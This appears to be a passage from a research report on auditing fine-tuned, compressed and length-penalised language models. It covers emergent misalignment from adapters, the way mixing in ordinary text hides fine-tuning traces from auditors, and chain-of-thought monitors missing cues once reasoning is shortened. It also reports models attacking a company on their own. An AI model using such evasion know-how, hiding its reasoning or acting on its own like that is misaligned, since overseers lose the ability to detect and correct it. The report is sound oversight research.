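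How much damage an adapter does depends heavily on the model it modifies. Domingues and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of training. For each behaviour they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If the rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 75%, for example, the shift is 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the adapters left the corresponding parts of the other 48 unchanged. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers produced almost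 no shift.

The usual test for emergent misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions and misses many changes in behaviour. Adapters trained on insecure code scored zero on it, even though they had shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores on the test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. An auditor therefore has to test an adapted model almost as widely as a new one, however small the adapter file is.

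Reading the training data would not be enough either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained adapters on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misbehaviour, and so did training on the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. The original model's internal activity on a question also partly predicted how badly an adapted model would answer it, explaining 20 to 50% of the variation in scores. The original model therefore helps determine what an adapter does, and adding an adapter does not make that model any less opaque.

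### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score on a task while changing the weights differently. Any matrix breaks down into a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that were nearly perpendicular to every original direction. A new direction can be nearly perpendicular to all the original ones because there are so many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the original ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

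Intruder dimensions made models forget things they had learned earlier. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original strength. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths test by only 0.1%. A developer who tests only the new task will miss this forgetting, because it affects other abilities. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after one task, but it caused more when the researchers trained a small model on six tasks in a row.

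Later work has made this picture less general. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found intruders in 91% of the layers of a Mistral model with a rank-256 adapter, in 8 to 17% for Llama and Qwen, and in none for OLMo-2. They derived a formula for when intruders appear:

critical multiple = layer's threshold / strength of the adapter's strongest direction.

The threshold depends only on the original weights. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the adapter's strongest direction has a strength of 2, the developer could make the adapter 1.5 times as strong before an intruder appeared. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over many weak directions, all below the threshold.

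The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of layers. Giving every layer the median value measured for its adapter worked just as well, but the formula needs no such measurements. Given one layer with intruders and one without, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. An auditor with little compute could use it to find risky layers from the weights, without running the model.

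*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) challenges the belief that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Earlier comparisons used only the learning rate that worked best for the new task. In experiments on GPT-2, a small model, lowering the rate for full fine-tuning produced models that learned more and forgot less than those trained with LoRA. How much a model forgets may therefore depend as much on the training settings as on the method.

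The differences also limit what a study of adapters can reveal about fully fine-tuned models. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features that were already common in the original training data, while full fine-tuning favours simple ones. If so, the rank-1 adapter that Ward and colleagues studied may have learned to reason differently from the fully fine-tuned model it nearly matched. Nief and colleagues could pass on traits through adapters but not by training all the weights, so findings about inherited traits in adapters may not apply to fully fine-tuned models either.

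### From narrow tests to ordinary fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use training data on one subject, and such training leaves unusually clear evidence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a way to find out what a model was trained on without seeing the data:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts.
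2. Record the internal activity of a middle layer at the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract one model's activity from the other's and average the differences.
4. Translate the average difference into words, or add a magnified version of it to the fine-tuned model while it answers ordinary questions.

In one test, researchers asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the magnified difference added, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

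Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models that they or other researchers had trained to assert false facts, give bad advice, express a love of cats or conceal a secret word. They gave the results to an AI agent that could also send each model five prompts. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was harder, and the agent with the results did well on only 30% of the models.

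The method compares internal activity, so it does not require a separate adapter file. It still worked when the researchers replaced the exact starting model with a version from before chat training. This would help an auditor who has only that earlier version.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do slightly better in training by learning to lean towards baking whatever the text is about. When the researchers removed this tendency, the models got worse at predicting the training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

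Ordinary fine-tuning is much less likely to give a model such a bias, because the examples cover many subjects. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after general chat training, and weaker ones after training for a broad field. When they added one ordinary web text for every ten narrow ones in the training data of three small models, the traces weakened substantially. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. A developer could therefore hide what a model had learned with little extra compute, although some of the models learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was added.

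Developers usually choose a rank well above 1, but the results may still apply to their adapters. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, by Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, reports that the changes LoRA learns often have a much lower effective rank than the one the developer chose. The paper measures this with stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions divided by the square of the largest strength. An adapter with four directions of strength 10, 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.1, so it behaves almost like a rank-1 adapter. Researchers might then understand most of the change by interpreting only its strongest direction.

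The dependable test for an adapter trained on mixed data is still to remove it and compare the model's answers with and without it. This works regardless of the training data, but the auditor has to ask about the topics the adapter affected. If the pharmacists' adapter made the model deceptive only about finance, comparing answers to 1,000 questions about drugs would not reveal the deception.

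## Small, quantized and pruned models

A rank-1 adapter is easier to study than the model it modifies, mainly because it is so small. If the same holds for whole models, a developer with only enough compute for a small model also gets one that is easier to understand. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, said in Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better*, "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters."

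According to the article, cause and effect are easier to work out in small models but often still difficult. Its main example of a small model is phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters and comes from Microsoft. Microsoft was not short of chips, so a model's small size is weak evidence that its developer lacked compute.

### A model short enough to read

Some models are so small that a person can read them from start to finish. In an opinion piece, Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Compact AI*, T. Menzies describes BareLogic, a program he wrote for teaching. It handles problems such as choosing the best settings for a piece of software. There can be thousands of combinations, and testing each one is slow, so the program picks a few to test:

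1. It tests four random combinations and ranks the results.
2. It trains a simple classifier to separate the best results from the rest.
3. It tests the untried combination that the classifier rates most likely to be among the best, then goes back to step 2.
4. When it has used up its allowance of tests, it returns the best combination and a decision tree built from all the results.

Menzies tried this on 63 tasks. Eight tests closed 62% of the gap between an average combination and the best one, 16 closed nearly 80%, and 32 closed almost 90%. Going to 64 barely helped. Running every task 20 times took three minutes on a laptop.

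A decision tree built from 32 examples has at most 32 leaves, so it contains at most 31 yes-or-no tests. An auditor can read all of them and compare each with the examples that produced it, which nobody can do with even the smallest language model.

Menzies thinks so few examples are enough because software, despite its complexity, tends to end up in a handful of outcomes. Language doesn't, and he uses large language models for jobs such as condensing his arguments. His tasks are also limited by a scarcity of test results rather than chips, so a company with unlimited compute would have the same reason to use BareLogic.

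### One GPU and an open record

For language, scarcity leads to something much less readable. Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, set out to learn what an independent researcher could do with a single Nvidia L20, a chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. The result is a language model with 134.5 million parameters. Li compared it with two models of almost the same size:

| Model | Training tokens | Chips | Average score on six tests |
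|---|---|---|---|
| L20-Edu-135M | 13 billion | 1 L20 | 0.415 |
| SmolLM-135M | 600 billion | 64 H100s | 0.477 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2 trillion | 64 H100s | 0.492 |

L20-Edu-135M scored 87% as high as SmolLM-135M with about 2% of the training text. Li warns against reading much into the score ratio, which makes the two models look closer than they are. Most of the tests are multiple choice, so guessing alone would average about 0.29. Measured from that baseline, L20-Edu-135M gained only two-thirds as much as SmolLM-135M.

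All three models are transformers of a similar shape. Having one chip instead of 64 changed how much text the model learned from, but hardly changed its design.

Li's project stands out for its documentation. Li gives the sources and token counts of the training text and releases the training settings, loss curves and raw test results. For the last 3 billion tokens, Li also reports counts for each filter. The filters examined 9.7 million documents, kept 3.0 million, and rejected 23 that overlapped with the test questions. Li also reports a failed attempt at reinforcement learning on school maths problems, which lowered the number of correct answers from 24 out of 1,319 to 16.

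The record still has gaps. Li ran each stage once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance. Li also never trained a version without the filters to see whether they helped. When Li wrote the paper, someone still had to check the licence and exact version of each dataset, and an auditor with the wrong version can't rebuild the model.

A company could publish the same kind of record for a model with 3 trillion parameters, or release a small model without one, but a small model's record takes far less compute to verify. Training on the first 10 billion tokens took about 72 hours on Li's one chip, so a sceptical outsider could repeat it, or run the missing experiment without filters. Repeating the 8-billion-parameter run described earlier would take 330,000 hours on a faster chip.

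Researchers can't tell what the 134.5 million weights do from the record or the model's size, so they would still need SAEs. The model represents each token with 576 numbers. With 16 features for each of those numbers, the ratio used earlier, one SAE has 10.6 million weights, and SAEs for all 30 layers have 318 million. That is more than twice the size of the model, as it was for the 8-billion-parameter one. But the SAEs are 54 times smaller than the larger model's, and people or other models would have to label 276,000 features instead of two million.

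### Crowding in narrow networks

Those features may be harder to label one by one. L20-Edu-135M has 576 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter model, so its features must overlap more if it represents as many.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with toy networks that squeeze features into a few dimensions and then try to recover them. Suppose a network stores five features in a plane, as arrows 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is on, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and discard any result that isn't positive, which leaves only the first feature.

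When the first and third features are both on, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the subtraction removes both. The second feature is off, but it lies between them and has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network recovers it instead.

Extra dimensions relieve the crowding. For *n* features in *d* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two features is at least

(*n* − *d*) / (*d* × (*n* − 1)).

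Five features in two dimensions give a minimum of 0.375, the same value as the five arrows. The minimum falls to 0.167 in three dimensions, 0.063 in four and zero in five. When there are far more features than dimensions, it is close to 1/*d*. With 65,536 features, the minimum squared overlap is 7.5 times as high in a network with 576 dimensions as in one with 4,096.

Real models follow this pattern, at least in the vectors they use to choose the next token. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, in GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this approach treats tokens as the basic features. The result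 is therefore good evidence that token vectors overlap more in narrower models, but only indirect evidence that the representations of concepts do.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that encouraging superposition could help small models match larger ones. If they are right, developers short of compute have a reason to increase it.

A narrow network has another option, which is to leave features out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 features, about 50 of which were active at a time. Wide networks represented every feature. Below a critical width, the networks represented some features and dropped the rest. The critical width grows in proportion to

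active features × log(all features / active features),

which is 50 × log(200), or about 265, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the data. The number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width, so an even narrower network was less crowded. When some features occurred more often than others, the networks tended to drop the rare ones.

If small language models do the same, they have fewer features for an auditor to find. They would also be poor stand-ins for large models, because the missing features would be the unusual ones, which an auditor may care about most.

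Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a way to measure crowding in a real network. They train an SAE, work out each feature's share *p* of the total activity, and compute

effective features = exp(−Σ *p* × log *p*).

Two equally active features count as 2, but if one has 90% of the activity and the other 10%, they count as only 1.38. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, which is 2.5 for five equally active features in two neurons. On 100 toy networks, the results correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

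Bereska and colleagues give both 5,600 and 10,000 as the number of effective features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Both figures are more than ten times the number of neurons. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks, not to count features in absolute terms.

Their experiments also show that reducing a network's dimensions does not always produce superposition. Networks that sort or reverse short sequences failed, rather than overlapping features, once they had fewer dimensions than effective features. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features all the time. In language, most concepts are absent from most sentences. A small language model has fewer parts to examine than a large one, but each part may therefore mix more meanings.

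### Rounding the weights

Many small models are compressed copies of bigger ones. Scarcity has a clearer role here, although often it is the user who is short of memory. A hospital whose only chip has 8 gigabytes of memory can't run the 16-gigabyte version of an 8-billion-parameter model, but it can run a 4-bit copy that takes up 4 gigabytes. Companies with plenty of chips also quantize their models to save money.

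The simplest quantization method rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value, much as DeepSeek does with the numbers in its cache. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the permitted values are 0.1 apart with 4 bits and about 0.0055 apart with 8 bits.

Developers usually judge the result by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*),

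where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. Lower is better.

A steady perplexity doesn't guarantee that the model still works the same way inside. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B and ran the original and rounded versions on the same text. Duan measured the features in both versions with an SAE trained on the original model, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

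| Bits per weight | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Gemma predicted text better after being rounded to 7 bits, even though 18.7% of its active features had changed noticeably. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that the rounding had done no harm.

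The improvement may be an artifact of the test. Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, which is very high, partly because the test cut the text into short blocks. In a second test with longer passages, it was 46. Perplexity still improved at 7 bits, and also improved at 6 bits, where only half of the features had survived. So the mismatch between perplexity and feature survival appeared in both tests.

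The survival rates depend on the correlation cutoff Duan chose. Lowering it to 0.8 raises Pythia's survival at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits had blurred rather than disappeared. At 4 bits, however, more than half of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5.

Real 4-bit models may do better than Duan's simulated ones. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, while developers often use methods that choose the rounded values more carefully. Duan's models also weren't trained with rounding, whereas DeepSeek rounded V4.1-Flash's cache to 4 bits during training so the model could adapt.

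An auditor can predict fairly well which features quantization puts at risk. When Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activity in the original model, 92% of the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with only 5% of the bottom quarter. Strong signals survive because they stand out above the small amount of noise that rounding adds everywhere.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, unlike training with sparse weights from the start. It saves memory and time only if the hardware or software can skip the zeros. The oldest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. A newer method, Wanda, also uses the size of the input that each weight multiplies.

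Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is usually around 10, while another is 0.5 and its input is around 1. The first contributes about 1 to the output and the second about 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller. Wanda removes the second because it contributes less, so the output changes less. A third method, SparseGPT, also accounts for how the inputs vary together.

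Retraining SAEs for every pruned copy would take a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to reuse the old ones. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, then compared SAEs trained on the original models with new ones trained on the pruned models. In a middle layer of Gemma, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and the new one explained 88.3%.

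The gap was wider for the MLP output, where the figures were 63.1% and 75.0%. That comparison may not be fair, because the pruned model's loss without any SAE should be the same in both measurements, but the paper lists it as 5.06 in one and 3.13 in the other.

The old SAE was also better for some interventions. In one test, researchers change a single attribute, such as a city's country, and check whether other attributes stay the same. On the MLP output, the old SAE scored 0.55 for the country attribute and the new one scored 0.19. Gupte and colleagues concluded that developers may not need to retrain SAEs for every compressed version of a model.

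An SAE can reconstruct a pruned model's activity almost perfectly even when the model no longer works. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. The share of activity that Google's SAE failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it could barely predict text. An auditor therefore needs to check both the features and the model's behaviour.

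An auditor who trains a new SAE for the pruned model would have to label most of the features again, even if pruning had not changed the model. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4% of the features matched closely.

This also casts some doubt on their other results. After Wanda pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of the features in the original model's SAE had a match in the pruned model's SAE. A pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. Both SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would mean that part of the agreement comes from the SAEs and not from the model.

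This doubt applies less to comparisons between features within one model. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features rely on weights that many other features share. Duan also found frequently active features more vulnerable, and found that rounding and magnitude pruning mostly damaged the same features.

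The survival of rare features is encouraging for anyone looking for unusual behaviour, but the features that survive are not necessarily the important ones. Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found that the 100 best-preserved affected the output about as much as the 100 worst-preserved.

### When interventions stop working

Auditors also use features to change a model's behaviour, and pruning impairs this more than it impairs reconstruction. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half the weights of four models, kept the original SAEs and ran two tests. The bias test switched off features linked to a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, and measured whether a classifier stopped relying on it. The selectivity test switched off the features for one concept and checked whether this affected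 only that concept. The table shows how much each score changed after pruning.

| Model | Test | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Bias | −93% | −79% | −56% |
| Pythia-70M | Selectivity | −17% | −20% | −19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bias | −36% | −12% | −19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity | −71% | −27% | −28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Bias | −29% | −10% | −16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Selectivity | −51% | −32% | −34% |
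| Mistral-7B | Bias | 0% | +5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Selectivity | −58% | −8% | −21% |

Most of this damage did not show up in overall scores. One such score measures how well a model's predictions hold up when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activity. In Gemma-2-2B, magnitude pruning lowered this score only from 0.987 to 0.968, but it lowered selectivity by 71%.

Gupte and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the average squared change each one causes in a layer's output. In the example with two weights, this change is 1 for magnitude pruning and 0.25 for Wanda. The explanation fits the poor results of magnitude pruning in most rows. If it were right, SparseGPT should also do best, but Wanda did better in six of the eight rows.

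The paper describes the losses from Wanda and SparseGPT on these tests as within 15 to 25%, but selectivity fell by more than that in both Gemma models. The scores were only 0.045 to 0.060 before pruning, so small absolute changes produce large percentage changes.

Averaged over all the tests, pruning did the most damage to Gemma-2-2B's middle layers, although it changed the output of those layers the least. The researchers suspect that the damage builds up in earlier layers and carries forward. With Wanda pruning, removing fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones lowered the pruned model's perplexity from 212 to 148, but they report only perplexity for that experiment, so the features may not have improved.

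### What an audit of the full model still proves

Suppose an auditor has examined the 16-bit version of a model and a hospital runs a 4-bit copy. The audit's findings about the training data, the teacher model and the licences still apply, because rounding the weights doesn't change the model's history. The record only needs to add who compressed the model, how, and with what sample text, if any.

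Findings about a model's behaviour need to be tested again on its compressed copy. Perplexity is averaged over every token in a text, so it would barely change if the copy answered a few dangerous questions differently. A hospital using the copy can rerun the original audit's questions, and doing so takes less memory than it did on the original model.

Checking whether feature labels still apply takes little compute. The auditor runs both versions of the model on the same text and compares each feature's activity, as Duan did. With 500,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 40 seconds on one chip. At 8 bits, nearly all the labels should still apply. At 4 bits, the auditor should assume that a label no longer applies until the comparison shows otherwise.

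If the hospital uses a feature as an alarm, the auditor has to compare the feature's activity levels before and after rounding, as well as checking their correlation. If rounding halved the activity everywhere, the correlation would still be 1, but an alarm set at the original level might never go off. If the levels have moved, the auditor has to change the alarm's threshold.

Explanations that involve several features are more fragile. If a circuit depends on ten features and each has an 81% chance of surviving, as in Gemma at 7 bits, the chance that all ten survive is only 12%, assuming independence. The real figure could be higher, since the circuit may rely on strong features, and a blurred feature may still work well enough. To check whether the circuit still works, a researcher has to repeat the test of disabling its parts in the compressed copy. Any feature that a developer switches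 off or amplifies to control the model also has to be retested there.

A company that releases only one compressed version can avoid most of this work by auditing that version instead of the original. When the weights are open, anyone can compress the model with different settings, and no auditor can examine every copy. The auditor could publish the SAE along with a fixed sample of text and the original model's feature readings for that text. A hospital that compresses the model could run the same text through its copy and see which feature labels still hold.

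## Shorter written reasoning and reasoning without words

Rounding a model's weights can disable an alarm built on one of its features, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought needs only the text. Generating that text takes a lot of compute. In the earlier example, 10,000 tokens of reasoning accounted for 98% of the compute used to generate an answer. At 5 milliseconds a token, a lone user of the 8-billion-parameter model waits 50 seconds for that reasoning, and its KV cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes. Cutting the reasoning by 65% would cut the compute for generation by 64%, without new chips or a new architecture.

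### What monitors get from the text

One AI model now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text to stop it before it does harm, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The text also helps after an incident. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, policy researcher Peter Wildeford said in Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (2026).

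A model's written reasoning is informative because a transformer needs it to solve hard problems. In a 32-layer model, each token passes once through layers 1 to 32, and later layers can't send results back to earlier ones. To build on a result from layer 32, the model has to write a token, which then starts at layer 1. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long chains of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, and that the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, will probably require such chains.

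A model can solve a problem in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, if the problem is easy enough. For earlier models, it had to be very easy. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, recounts that these models had trouble combining even two facts without writing. For example, a model might know that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 and know which drugs depend on CYP3A4, but still fail to say which drugs depend on the enzyme that clarithromycin blocks unless it first wrote "CYP3A4".

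### Rewards for brevity

Developers usually shorten reasoning with reinforcement learning, by adding a term for length to the reward. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used versions of this method, in a study from the University of Sheffield and the drug company AstraZeneca.

ThinkPrune imposes a hard limit by stopping every attempt after *L* tokens. The reward is 1 if the remaining text gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so there is no incentive to shorten an attempt that already fits within the limit.

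L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalises any distance from it:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.0002, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.6 against a target of 1,000. A correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.9, because L1 also penalises stopping early.

The group length penalty comes from the team behind Moonshot's Kimi models. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a length score relative to the others:

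λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The reward is "correct" plus β × λ, where β is a fixed weight and λ is the length score. If a wrong answer has a positive λ, it counts as zero, so a wrong answer never gains from being short. Three correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens have length scores of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. If the model later learns to write 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens, the scores are the same. The pressure to be brief therefore continues as long as attempts differ in length, whereas ThinkPrune's stops at the limit.

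DeepSeek used an exponential token penalty to give V4.1-Flash adjustable levels of reasoning effort. L1 subtracts a fixed amount for each excess token, while an exponential penalty changes by a fixed factor with each token. Whoever sets the effort level also decides how much reasoning a monitor can read, and a customer who pays by the token has a reason to set it low.

These methods, like Tencent's training of Hy4 flash to write less, are weak evidence of a chip shortage, because reasoning text costs every company money and makes users wait.

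### Predicting the model's next answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained adapters for three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition maths problems. They tested L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and the other two methods at one setting each, giving five settings per model and 15 in all.

Nobody can directly observe whether a chain of thought matches the computation behind it, so the researchers measured something more practical: whether reading the text helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The test works like this:

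1. The model reads a description of a patient, says whether she has diabetes, and writes its reasoning.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the description and the answer but not the reasoning. It predicts the model's answer for a similar patient.
3. The observer predicts again with the reasoning in front of it.

The faithfulness score is the improvement, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

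score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For the original Olmo model, observers were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. They gained 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, a score of 38.4%. The experiment used three observer models and seven tasks, which also included predicting heart disease, income and whether an employee would quit.

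| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo's reasoning by about 70% and roughly halved its score, to about 21%. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to about 350 tokens, but its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

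Length alone can't explain this pattern. For Qwen3-8B, the looser the L1 target, the more the score fell. Qwen3-4B with the 3,000-token target wrote nearly as much as before training, but its score still dropped six points.

### Less predictable answers

Scores fell mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. If a model answers "yes" for the same patient six times out of ten, an observer predicting its answer can be right at most 60% of the time, whatever the reasoning contains. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always guesses the model's most common answer. For Olmo, this maximum fell from 73.0% to as low as 47.1%. Across the 15 settings, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

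The clearest case is Olmo on the diabetes task. Before L1 training, it answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the rest, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, but a doctor comparing the explanations from before and after training might not have noticed a problem.

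Some of the loss comes from the text. The lower ceiling explains more than half of the drop in eight of the 11 settings, but only about a quarter of it for Qwen3-4B with the two tighter L1 targets. The reasoning was also least useful where an auditor would need it most, on pairs of similar people who got different answers. Even the original models' reasoning made observers slightly worse at predicting these answers. For example, Olmo answered "no" for one patient, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor rather than her low genetic risk. All three observers therefore expected another "no" for a similar patient with medium genetic risk, but Olmo answered "yes". Shorter reasoning lowered observers' scores on such pairs by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

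No model in the study trained on the same maths problems without a length penalty, so the extra maths training may have caused some of the inconsistency. ThinkPrune comes closest to such a control because it doesn't penalise short attempts, and it didn't lower the score of Qwen3-8B or Olmo. That suggests that maths training is not harmful in itself, and that a developer who wants shorter reasoning should start with ThinkPrune, the gentlest method, which still removed 42% of Qwen3-8B's text.

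### Catching an outside influence

A monitor usually only has to detect when something improper has influenced the model, which is a narrower job than predicting every answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether a monitor that saw only the reasoning could detect its effect. In one version, the cue revealed the user's opinion, to see whether the model would agree with it to please the user. In the other, a medical exam question came with a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong.

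Scoring this is awkward because a model may give the wrong answer without any help from the cue. The researchers used a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, which first estimates the share of such answers that the cue caused:

share caused = (rate with cue − rate without) / rate with cue.

If the cue raises the rate of answer A from 20% to 50%, it caused at least 60% of the A answers. A monitor that flags 54% of them has caught 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%, of the minimum it should catch. The final score multiplies this by how often the monitor leaves an answer unflagged when it should, averaged over prompts with and without the cue. If that rate is 90% in both cases, the monitor scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

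Flattery stayed easy to detect. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still began by summarizing the user's views and then tied the answer to them, which takes only a sentence.

On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the text relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83.

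The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that followed the cue, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored it rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B kept mentioning the cue, but only as agreeing with a conclusion the model presented as its own. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. Cues also had a stronger effect on several of the Olmo and Qwen3-4B versions. For example, the group penalty increased the effect on Olmo of a claim about what doctors most often diagnose from 0.25 to 0.39.

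Earlier evidence is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two studies. In one, a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. In the other, a length penalty hid reasoning on toy tasks.

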